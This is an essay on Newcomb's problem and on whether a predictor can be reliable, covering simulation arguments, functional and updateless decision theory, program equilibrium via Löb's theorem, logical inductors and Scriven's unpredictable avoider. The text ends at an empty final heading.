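Nozick defended two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, they would want the agent to take both boxes. Neal replies that if the agent is the predictor's copy, there may be no friend looking on, and that a friend who was there and understood the situation would recommend taking only the opaque box.

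Many people feel sure that one should take one box when the predictor is nearly perfect, and this intuition has counted in favour of EDT. Neal concludes that if only a simulation can be nearly perfect, CDT also recommends taking one box in those cases, so the intuition no longer supports either theory over the other. Lewis, by contrast, would have taken the thousand no matter how reliable the predictive process was, because taking it would not affect whether he got the million.

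### What the sum assumes

The argument works only if the copy is conscious. Someone who thinks a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour without having any experience can conclude that they are the original because they have experiences. In that case, Neal would treat the simulation like a forecast based on categories and recommend taking both boxes.

The argument also requires the copy to care about the original. The predictor will presumably switch the copy off once it has chosen, so the copy gets nothing whatever it chooses. If it is indifferent to the original's winnings, the agent should decide as though it were certainly the original, and EDT and CDT conflict as before. Neal calls this indifference bizarre and doubts that it is even coherent. He argues that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so anyone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason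 to care about their own future. He seems to conclude this too quickly, because people expect to live through their own future, while the copy will not live to spend the money. Neal's 2006 paper makes a safer suggestion, that the agent had always meant to give the money to charity. But the copy needs only a little concern for the original. If the agent is equally likely to be either one, taking one box has the higher expected value as long as a dollar for the original matters more to the copy than a tenth of a cent would matter to the original.

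It is also doubtful whether this is still Newcomb's problem. The standard agent knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but an agent who may be the copy does not. Neal accepts that a strict reader could reject the case for this reason. Neal would then say that a Newcomb problem with very high accuracy is impossible. He also sets aside a worry that would be serious in reality, which is that someone who knows a predictor can simulate them might suspect that the whole scene is a simulation, with no original and no money.

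### Computing the same function

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, leads to one-boxing by different reasoning. On this theory, a decision is the output of an algorithm, and the agent should ask what would happen if that algorithm gave one output or another. Two calculators that add 6288 and 1048 both display 7336 because they compute the same sum, though neither influences the other. Likewise, if the predictor makes its forecast by computing the same function the agent uses to decide, the forecast and the choice must agree. The agent then finds the million if the function's output is "one box" and only the thousand if it is "both".

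John Leslie (1991) had suggested something similar in reply to Lewis. If an exact double of Leslie lives in the other half of the universe, and Leslie wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone appropriately in his own half. He called this "quasi-causing" and said that it is just as good as true causation for making sure that something happens, though it is not true causation.

According to Schwarz, the main intuition behind Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is that we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how well it serves the agent. People who take one box usually leave with more money, so on this view a decision theory should count their choice as rational. Schwarz also describes the opposing view, that taking one box can be irrational even though one-boxers end up richer.

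FDT doesn't require the copy to be conscious or to care about anyone, and an agent who is certain of being the original still takes one box. On this view, the predictor doesn't need to know every detail of the agent's brain, as long as it knows the function that leads from the problem to the choice and can compute it. It is unclear how closely the predictor's function must resemble the agent's. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper in favour of FDT, acknowledges that a full statement of the theory needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, and of what would follow if a computation had a different output from its actual one.

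### MacAskill's objection

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor need not compute anything like the agent's function. It might know only where the agent comes from, and rely on Scots tending to take one box and the English tending to take both. Or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour. In such cases FDT seems to treat the link between forecast and choice as a mere correlation and to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill thinks most ways of forecasting a choice are like this, so FDT would usually not recommend taking one box, the result that was supposed to motivate the theory.

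MacAskill then argues that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of predictor. Suppose a physical condition, such as a brain lesion, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money appears because someone looks for the lesion and fills the box for those who have it. This person is making a forecast, so a follower of FDT will presumably want to take one box. Between these cases are people who look for the lesion but only partly understand what they are doing. One could also make the physical process gradually more complicated until it resembled a predictor. He finds it implausible that a tiny change in such a series should switch the right answer from two boxes to one.

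MacAskill's third argument is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours. He thinks the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary, and that it is just as arbitrary to say that a predictor runs the agent's algorithm.

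Abram Demski suggested a reply to MacAskill: defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing when the predictor relies on something like nationality. MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Neal's recommendations count against this answer, because he favors taking both boxes when the predictor uses categories and one box when it uses a simulation. He thinks many people would agree once they pictured each method in detail, so a theory whose advice depends on the method may match what people find reasonable.

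*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* also defends the theory by arguing that if the choice and the forecast are assumed to depend on the same computation, the answer to Newcomb's problem must be to take one box. That may be right, but MacAskill objects that nobody has said when the assumption holds. A critic in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* has heard many of the theory's supporters reply that the agent might be the simulation. This is Neal's argument, with the same assumptions about consciousness and concern, and it doesn't help with the case of the Scots and the English.

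The lack of a sharp line may be less serious than MacAskill suggests. Let d be the agent's probability that the predictor computes the same function as the agent, and suppose that otherwise the forecast is unrelated to that function. Taking one box gains $999,000 in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so the expected gain is d × $1,000,000 − $1,000. As the predictor becomes less like the agent, d can fall gradually, and the gain shrinks with it. The advice switches to taking both boxes when d falls below one in a thousand, but near that point the two choices are worth almost the same. In Neal's calculation, the agent's probability of being a copy would also fall gradually as the predictor's model of the agent became cruder, because there is no obvious point at which a model of a person becomes detailed enough to be conscious.

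The argument about calculators is harder to answer, because d would have to be the probability that something is true, and MacAskill denies that there is any fact of the matter. In Newcomb's problem, part of the ambiguity seems to disappear, because how the predictor uses the computer's output fixes what the output means. If the predictor puts the money in the box when the computer displays "two", then "two" means that the agent will take one box. This doesn't settle which steps inside the computer have to correspond to the agent's reasoning, and the cases between a lesion and a full simulation depend on that.

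### Does high accuracy require a simulation?

Neither Neal nor Aaronson shows that a simulation is the only route to high accuracy. A predictor can forecast the total a competent accountant will write under a column of figures by adding up the figures. What she remembers while she works doesn't affect the total, and if her pencil breaks, she will find another and start again. Careful reasoning tends to correct for such accidents, so a predictor can often reach a careful reasoner's conclusion without following every thought that led to it.

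Because Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer, the predictor would have to know which arguments the agent accepts. For some people this is easy to find out. Lewis wrote that he would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was, so anyone who had read his paper could have forecast his choice with great confidence. A commenter on Aaronson's post similarly argued that if the argument about being the copy became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew it and accepted it.

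A coarser model could therefore leave out most of the brain and represent the arguments the agent knows, the weight it gives each, and how likely it is to change its mind. Such a model goes beyond category prediction because it follows the agent's own reasons. It might also compute the agent's function well enough for FDT to recommend one box. But it would probably not be conscious, in which case Neal's calculation would not apply and he would recommend taking both boxes. So such a predictor could be very accurate without giving a follower of CDT any reason to take one box.

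Aaronson's letter-counting agent does not refute this. The agent could base its choice on a memory of summer camp, but the predictor only has to be right about what the agent will actually do. Most people who think hard about the boxes presumably don't count letters. When a student suggested that limited data would usually be enough, Aaronson agreed that it probably would. He had once written a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right 70 to 80 percent of the time. He couldn't beat it, although he knew exactly how it worked. One student held it to exactly 50 percent and said he just used his free will. The program could learn from a long run of earlier key presses, though, while Newcomb's agent chooses only once.

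The accuracy a coarser model can reach depends on how many agents are like that student. Suppose the model is always right about people with settled views and no better than chance about the rest, and that the unsettled make up a share s of both the one-boxers and the two-boxers. Its reliability is then 1 − s/2. It reaches 0.99 if no more than 2 percent of people are unsettled, but reaching 0.9999 requires no more than 1 in 5,000. It is hard to believe that so few human beings are unsettled, which supports Neal's view that categories and summaries will not produce near-certainty.

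A simulation has trouble with some of the same people. If an agent's choice depends on the exact timing of a thought, a slightly inaccurate simulation will get it wrong about as often as a coarse model does. If the choice depends on quantum details, no measurement could give the predictor the information it needs. Simulation does better than a coarse model only when the choice depends on something the predictor can measure but the coarse model would leave out, such as the name of a counsellor at summer camp.

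## The view that the predictor must prove what the agent will do

A simulation has to follow the agent's reasoning step by step, so if the agent thinks for a billion steps, the predictor has to compute about a billion steps too. But a predictor can often know what a program will do without running it. Take a program that goes through every even number up to 10¹⁰⁰ and prints "yes" if it finds one that is odd. No computer could finish the search, but a one-line proof shows that the program will never print "yes". A predictor could likewise prove from an agent's source code which choice the agent will make.

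Proving what the agent will do only works for agents that are programs. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026) in *49*, an AI safety podcast episode, that he might have a vague model of how another person's brain works but has no source code he could run. For programs, we can state exactly what the predictor must know, even when the agent can also read the predictor's code.

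### Why two programs cannot simply run each other

Suppose the predictor starts by running the agent. To find out what is in the opaque box, the agent starts by running the predictor. That copy of the predictor runs another copy of the agent, and so on. Neither program ever produces an output, so the predictor never fills the box.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) avoids an endless chain of simulations by only allowing programs that halt when they read one another. Alternatively, each program can act without simulating the other in a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 5 percent, the chain ends after 20 levels on average, but a predictor built this way guesses blindly 5 percent of the time.

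A program can also inspect the other program's text without running it. Game theorists study this in games where the players submit programs, and each program reads the other's code before it moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The earliest papers, from the 1980s onwards, all found the same simple program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, so each player gets 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1.

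Reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The identity check is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. A predictor that relied on this check would forecast one program with perfect reliability but have no basis for forecasting any other.

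Looser checks of a program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thinks the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Löb's theorem

A program can judge another by its behavior, however its code is written, if it searches for a proof of what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mihály Bárász and colleagues, 2014) describes such a program, called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements about what a program will do and about what PA can prove.

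Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which might seem to leave both defecting. Their cooperation follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

Take any sentence, and suppose PA can prove that *if* the sentence has a proof in PA, then it is true. Löb's theorem states that PA can then prove the sentence itself. This is surprising, because one might expect PA to be able to prove of every sentence that a proof of it would make it true. In fact, PA can do this only for sentences it can already prove. If □A means "PA can prove A" and ⊢ means "PA proves", the theorem is:

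If ⊢ (□A → A), then ⊢ A.

As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let A be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □A → A means that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it can prove a contradiction.

For the two FairBots, let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the derivation:

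1. By its code, FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Here the opponent is FairBot, so a proof of A would make A true. PA can verify this from the code, which gives ⊢ (□A → A).
2. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A.
3. A proof of A therefore exists, both programs find it, and they cooperate.

No program can search through all possible proofs, but a bounded form of the theorem gives the same result for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length, if that limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since had a computer check the argument for cooperation. Unlike the identity check, the argument still works if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

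FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Bárász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which additionally requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot meets this condition, but PA cannot prove that it does. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. To prove that the search fails, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. PrudentBot checks this condition using PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. A program with stronger axioms can thus prove that another program's search will fail without running that search.

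A predictor that fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box works like FairBot, except that it fills a box instead of making a move. If its axioms are true, it never fills the box for a two-boxer, so its accuracy about two-boxers is 100 percent. Its accuracy about one-boxers is the share of them for whom it finds a proof. EDT favours one-boxing once the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001, so the predictor needs to find proofs for only slightly more than one in a thousand one-boxers. This assumes that the agent cannot tell whether the predictor can prove that it will take one box.

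### An agent that acts on proofs

The agent, like the predictor, can search for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe such an agent as a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Like functional decision theory, UDT evaluates a choice by what would follow if the agent's algorithm produced it.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. For each payoff, it looks for a proof that one of its choices leads to it, and it makes the first choice for which it finds such a proof. If A is the number of boxes the agent takes and U is its payoff, it is looking for proofs of statements like

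A = 1 → U = $1,000,000.

In logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if an agent will not take one box, "if the agent takes one box, it gets a million dollars" and "if the agent takes one box, it gets nothing" are both true. Such a statement is called a spurious counterfactual when it misleads the agent about a choice.

Suppose a carelessly written agent can take $5 or $10, and the first proof it finds shows that if it takes the $10, it gets $0. So it takes the $5. The statement it proved is true because it never takes the $10. Löb's theorem can guarantee that such a proof exists, because if one did, the agent would take the $5 and make the statement true.

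Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing that an agent can avoid this by looking for the best payoff first. Suppose PA could prove that the agent will not take one box. It could then prove that taking one box leads to $1,001,000, since anything follows from a false assumption. The agent looks for the best payoff first and checks one-boxing before two-boxing, so it would find this proof and take one box. PA would then have proved something false about a finite computation, which is impossible if PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent will not take one box.

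### The agent that computes the forecast

Starting with the best payoff does not help if the agent can work out what is in the box. In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor in full. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it understands how the agent makes decisions.

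Vladimir Slepnev made it precise the following year. His agent examines all proofs up to some length M and makes the choice with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor examines proofs only up to a much shorter length N, but it has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor can reason as follows:

1. The agent has enough time to run the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains some amount X, which is either $1,000,000 or $0.
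2. It will therefore also prove that one-boxing leads to X and two-boxing leads to X + $1,000.
3. It will take both boxes unless it also finds a proof that one-boxing leads to more than X + $1,000.
4. Suppose it finds one and takes one box. Its proof system can then prove that it took one box, by listing the steps of its computation. It follows that the payoff was both exactly X and more than X + $1,000, which is a contradiction.
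5. The agent's proof system is consistent, so this cannot happen. The agent will take both boxes.

The predictor leaves the box empty. The agent runs the predictor, learns that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The predictor's argument can be short even if M is enormous, because the predictor doesn't have to retrace the agent's search, and a limit such as 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few symbols to write.

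A program that takes one box without looking for any proofs would have received $1,000,000, because the predictor could verify this from the program's code and would fill the box. The more capable agent receives $999,000 less because it can compute the forecast.

UDT was supposed to prevent losses like this, but UDT as Soares and Fallenstein formalize it does not prevent this one. An updateless agent decides as though it had not yet observed anything, so seeing an empty box would not change what it does. But this agent deduced the box's contents without seeing them, and the formalization does not make an agent disregard what it can deduce.

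The forecast is correct, but the agent knows what it is, so this is not the standard Newcomb problem. To keep the forecast secret from an agent with this much computing power, the predictor must close the box and also either hide its own program or make it too long to run.

### More computing power or stronger axioms

An agent with less computing power than the predictor one-boxes only if it can also prove that the forecast will match its choice. Two further versions of the problem show this. In each, one party has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms.

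The weaker axioms are PA, and the stronger ones are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever PA proves about numbers is true. In both versions, the agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst. If the predictor finds a proof that the agent will take one box, it fills the box; otherwise it leaves the box empty.

| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
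|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | Proofs in ZFC up to a length N | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Proofs in ZFC up to a length N | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | $1,000 |

Searching all proofs is an idealization, since no computer could finish the search.

In the first version, the agent can prove in ZFC that its taking one box is equivalent to PA proving that it will. ZFC can prove that whatever PA proves about the agent's choice is true. Conversely, the agent halts after finitely many steps, so if it takes one box, PA can prove this by listing the steps. The predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take one box, so the agent can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing leads to $1,000.

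The agent cannot prove that either choice leads to $1,001,000. If it found such a proof, it would make that choice, and ZFC would then prove two different payoffs for the same choice. It therefore looks next for a proof that a choice leads to $1,000,000, finds one for one-boxing, and takes one box. PA can prove that it does so, and the predictor fills the box. The agent knew that the forecast would match its choice, but it did not work out the forecast first and then respond to it. This is close to the situation in Newcomb's problem.

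In the second version, the agent has no limit on its search, so it can trace every step of the predictor's computation and prove what is in the box. It takes both boxes either way, because the best outcome it can prove comes from two-boxing, which leads to $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. The predictor can establish all this with a short proof in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

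The agent in the second version proves that if it takes one box, it gets $0. This is logically true, because the box is empty and the agent doesn't take one box anyway. But it is a spurious guide to which program would do well, since the predictor would have filled the box for a program that takes one box. The agent treats the forecast as independent of its choice, although the predictor derived the forecast from the algorithm that makes the choice.

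A follower of CDT would say that the agent's reasoning is fine, because the box is empty and leaving the $1,000 behind will not fill it. Another defence is that PA cannot prove that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent, so the agent has no proof that the forecast can be trusted to follow its choice. These are good reasons to take both boxes once the agent has computed the forecast, but they don't show that it was wise to compute it.

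A better theory would tell the agent what would have been in the box if its algorithm had produced a different output. Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody has such a theory. A deterministic algorithm can only produce the output it does, and they are not sure it makes sense to ask what would follow if it produced another.

### Choosing a policy before computing the forecast

The usual remedy is for the agent to choose a policy before it works out the forecast. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent will do for each thing it might learn. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the advantage with a case of blackmail. A researcher can predict what a wealthy trading program will do, and could release a virus that would cost them both at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out,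 paying is cheaper than refusing, so a program that decides at that point will pay, and the researcher will release the virus. If the program's policy is to refuse, the researcher will not release it.

An agent that can compute the forecast has four policies to choose from in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if PA can prove that the agent will take one box:

| Policy | Opaque box | Payoff |
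|---|---|---|
| Take one box, whatever the forecast | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes, whatever the forecast | Empty | $1,000 |
| Do what the forecast says | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | Empty | $0 |

The third row follows from Löb's theorem. If PA can prove that this agent will take one box, the predictor fills the box and the agent does take one box. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that the agent will take one box. But suppose the predictor instead left the box empty if and only if PA could prove that the agent will take both. By the same argument, PA could then prove that the agent will take both, and the agent would get only $1,000. Either forecast would turn out to be correct, so the forecast depends on how the predictor searches for a proof, and knowing everything about the agent is not enough to settle it.

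The fourth policy belongs to a counterpredictive agent, meaning that any forecast the agent learns about its own choice will be wrong. The claim that no predictor can be reliable about every reasoning agent starts from agents like this.

Taking one box regardless of the forecast does as well as any policy in the table, whichever of the two rules the predictor uses. But the agent has to find this policy before it computes the forecast, while it is still uncertain about facts it could in principle deduce. Ordinary probability theory handles this kind of uncertainty badly, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

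In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on whether statements will turn out to be true. The prices serve as probabilities, and no program with limited computing power can make money from them indefinitely without risking large losses. A logical inductor can therefore assign reasonable probabilities to the possible outputs of a long computation well before it finishes.

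*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that an agent run a logical inductor briefly and use its probabilities to choose a policy. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and uses the improved probabilities in the way the policy specifies. Suppose the agent can think for a billion steps and the predictor for a million. If the agent chooses its policy in the first thousand steps, the predictor can repeat those steps and see which policy the agent chose. At that point the agent does not yet know the forecast, so it can expect the forecast to depend on its policy, and it chooses to take one box.

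In one version, the predictor fills the box if it thinks the agent is at least 95 percent likely to take one box. The agent can then raise its expected winnings slightly, to about $1,000,050, by taking both boxes almost 5 percent of the time. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its probability that the agent will take one box, the agent does best by always taking one box.

### How long to think

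The agent chooses its policy after a short run of a logical inductor, and that run must not be too short or too long. If it is too short, the inductor's probabilities may be absurd, and a policy based on them could be terrible. If it is too long, the agent will already have worked out the forecast. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives no principled way to find the right length, and calls the method "just a dirty trick". A reader suggested using an even shorter run to decide how to use the short run, but then the agent has to decide how long the shorter run should be.

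An agent could instead spend some of its time on smaller practice problems and learn from them that committing early sometimes gives better results. This may work, but the agent might compute the forecast before it learns this.

Some agents may never be able to choose a policy before learning the forecast. Suppose a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only after predicting that the agent will plant flowers, which the agent dislikes but prefers to never existing. The agent can infer from its existence that the creator expected it to plant flowers. If its starting information already implies that it exists, it can infer the forecast before it chooses anything.

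Choosing a policy early also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment, which it occasionally does to learn. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it does. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and it never crosses except as an experiment. This is only a sketch, described in the post as not checked in detail. If it is right, the argument that lets two FairBots cooperate also keeps this agent from crossing a bridge that would have been safe.

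### Who counts as first

Another difficulty arises when both parties can commit. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise, they get nothing. One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. The human reasons that the agent will foresee the human's choice, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The agent therefore gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

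Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose by being better at prediction. Commenters on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which discusses a smaller version of the game, are less troubled and compare it to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A car with a rock on its accelerator would beat any sensible driver because it won't swerve. One commenter explains that being predictable has the same effect as a binding commitment, because it visibly removes some of a player's options. The agent in the number game can foresee that the human will write 9, so it has to treat the 9 as fixed when choosing its own number.

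The UDT agent could also adopt a policy of always writing 9. If the human knew this, they would do best to write 1. But if both players commit to 9 without taking account of each other, they both get nothing. Each player wants to be first in the sense that the other treats their number as fixed, which has little to do with who writes first.

Newcomb's problem does not involve this kind of contest, because the predictor has no stake in the outcome. It fills the box if it forecasts one-boxing, and it has no reason to seek a better deal by committing to leave the box empty. The agent only needs to commit to one-boxing early enough, and simply enough, for the predictor to prove that it will one-box.

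### Is the problem unfair to the agent?

One can object that "agent simulates predictor" is an unfair test of a decision theory. Any theory does badly if someone punishes the people who use it. In Filan's example, a clever person works out which decision theory someone follows, then punches them if it is "Caspar decision theory" and gives them $1 million if it isn't. Supporters of functional decision theory therefore call a problem fair only if the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, regardless of how it decides. They count Newcomb's problem as fair by this standard.

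It is less clear that "agent simulates predictor" passes the test. Two programs might both end up taking one box, one by committing to it at once and the other after a computation so long and complicated that the predictor finds no proof of what the program will do. The predictor fills the box for the first program and leaves it empty for the second, although they make the same choice.

The predictor's extra axiom lets it rely on the consistency of the agent's proof system. The agent can't usefully be given a matching axiom about the predictor's system, though the asymmetry may also seem unfair. If each system could prove the other consistent, each could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem both would be inconsistent.

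One reply is that the problem becomes fair if it is repeated. If the predictor is a logical inductor that can see how the agent behaved in a long series of earlier rounds, it will eventually learn any stable policy the agent follows, however complicated the agent's code is. The outcome will then depend only on the policy. This seems right, but the predictor now relies on the agent's past behavior instead of a proof, and the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses only once, so there are no earlier rounds to learn from.

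Others reply that an agent should try to do well even in unfair problems. Drescher's problem is a simplified version of difficulties that arise in bargaining, where the other side may have only a rough idea of how the agent thinks and still act on it. There is also no agreed definition of fairness for deciding whether the problem should count. Oesterheld thinks most people would agree that the outcome in a fair problem should depend on behaviour, but he doubts that this condition is enough.

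The complaint is stronger as a criticism of the predictor. If a predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't prove that the agent will one-box, it correctly predicts only the one-boxers whose reasoning is simple enough for it to find a proof. An agent that wants the million therefore has an incentive to simplify its reasoning, as long as it realizes this before it has computed the forecast.

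## The view that no predictor can be reliable about every reasoning agent

A predictor that relies on proofs will fail to predict agents whose reasoning is too complicated for it. A more powerful predictor would fail on fewer of them, but the philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that even the most powerful predictor would fail on some. He reasoned that an agent who can repeat the predictor's calculation can always find out the forecast and do something else.

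### Scriven's avoider

Scriven imagined a predictor and an "avoider", a person whose main aim is to stop anyone from correctly forecasting their choice. If the predictor announces its forecast, the avoider does something else. If the predictor keeps quiet, an avoider who has the same information and calculates equally well can work out the forecast and, again, do something else. Scriven concluded that nobody could predict the avoider's choice, even with perfect knowledge and unlimited calculation. His argument doesn't depend on physical randomness.

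The predictor can't solve this problem by working out a forecast and then reversing it. Lewis and Richardson (1966) explain in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the avoider repeats the whole calculation, including the reversal, and responds to the final forecast.

Lewis and Richardson object to Scriven's assumption that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too weak for this avoider, so Scriven has to assume that it can finish. He also has to assume that the avoider can finish, since otherwise the avoider never learns the forecast. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven took it for granted that some pair of amounts would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

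Suppose the predictor and the avoider can each find out what the other will do only by repeating all of the other's steps and then taking at least one more. If either can take only a million steps and the other uses two million, the one with fewer steps can't finish the calculation. They can't both finish, because each would need to take more steps than the other.

| | Avoider finishes | Avoider does not finish |
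|---|---|---|
| Predictor finishes | The forecast is wrong (possible only if the Compatibility Premise is true) | The forecast is correct |
| Predictor does not finish | The predictor has to guess, and the avoider does the opposite | Both have to guess |

The premise that a predictor and an avoider can both do enough calculation to finish against each other is easy to accept by accident. In principle, a predictor could do enough against any given avoider, and an avoider could do enough against any given predictor, but the premise doesn't follow from this.

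But a predictor doesn't always have to retrace the agent's steps. In Drescher's problem, the predictor finds a short proof that the agent will take both boxes, and the agent has enough time to run the predictor. Both finish, and the forecast is correct, because the agent wants money and doesn't mind being predictable. An avoider in the same position would make the forecast false. But correct reasoning from true information can't lead to a false forecast, so a predictor that reasons this way would never reach a forecast about this avoider. This supports Lewis and Richardson's conclusion that Scriven had refuted his own hidden premise.

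Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider with no limit on its calculation, who puts off choosing until it has either worked out the forecast or established that the predictor cannot finish. Any predictor with a finite limit would fail against it. But if the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which they deny is possible even in principle. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has ample time to think but must eventually choose.

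A predictor could try to be reliable by waiting to forecast until the agent no longer has time to respond. Neal mentions the philosopher Peter Slezak's proposal to use an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, which might detect a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the agent is aware of it. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between forecast and choice. An agent that has to deliberate before the predictor fills the boxes might influence what goes into them, and EDT and CDT would then no longer clearly conflict.

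### The diagonal proof

Scriven's argument becomes a proof if the predictor and the agent are both programs. Let P be any predictor that reads an agent's code, always halts, and outputs either "one" or "two". Now write an agent D that does the following:

1. Obtain a copy of D's own code, which a standard programming technique makes possible.
2. Run P on that code.
3. If P outputs "one", take both boxes. If P outputs "two", take one box.

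Since P always halts, D always makes a choice, and P forecasts that choice incorrectly. The same argument applies to every predictor of this kind, so each one is wrong about at least one agent.

Flipping coins doesn't help the predictor. If P flips a fixed number of coins before it answers, D can calculate from P's code how likely each answer is and take the option that P is less likely to forecast. P will then be right about D at most half the time.

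Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. Alan Turing used one to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Dorst (2022) summarizes the proof in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if it is predicted to halt and halting if it is predicted to run forever.

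The proof about D shows that every predictor gets some agent wrong, but it doesn't show that every predictor gets the same agent wrong. Lewis and Richardson accept the weaker claim, and point out that Scriven wanted the stronger one. For programs like D, the stronger claim is false. Once P and D are fixed, D always makes the same choice. If D takes both boxes, a predictor that outputs "two" for everybody is right about D. So is a predictor that runs D and reports what it did. D can't defeat this new predictor, because D's code runs P, not the new predictor.

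A predictor that runs any agent for up to a trillion steps and reports its choice is right about the enormous class of agents that decide within that limit. None of these agents can work out the forecast in time to do the opposite, since the forecast just reports what they do. The agents that can defeat this predictor take longer than a trillion steps to decide and have time to run it on themselves.

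A predictor can therefore be wrong about D and still be reliable in Newcomb's problem, where R is its reliability about the agents who actually face the boxes. The proof rules out a predictor that is reliable about every possible agent, which the problem doesn't require. Neal's participants are human beings, and he allows a few unusual people who don't satisfy all his conditions. If 1 in 100 one-boxers and 1 in 100 two-boxers behaved like D, and the predictor were right about everyone else, R would be 0.99.

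D also has an odd motive, because it will give up money to prove the forecast wrong. When P forecasts two-boxing, the opaque box is empty, and D takes only that box and leaves with nothing. Neal's participants care only about money, so one who worked out that the box was empty would take both boxes and make the forecast correct. Such an agent can falsify a forecast of one-boxing, but a forecast of two-boxing would stay true even if the agent knew it.

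### The paradox of predictability

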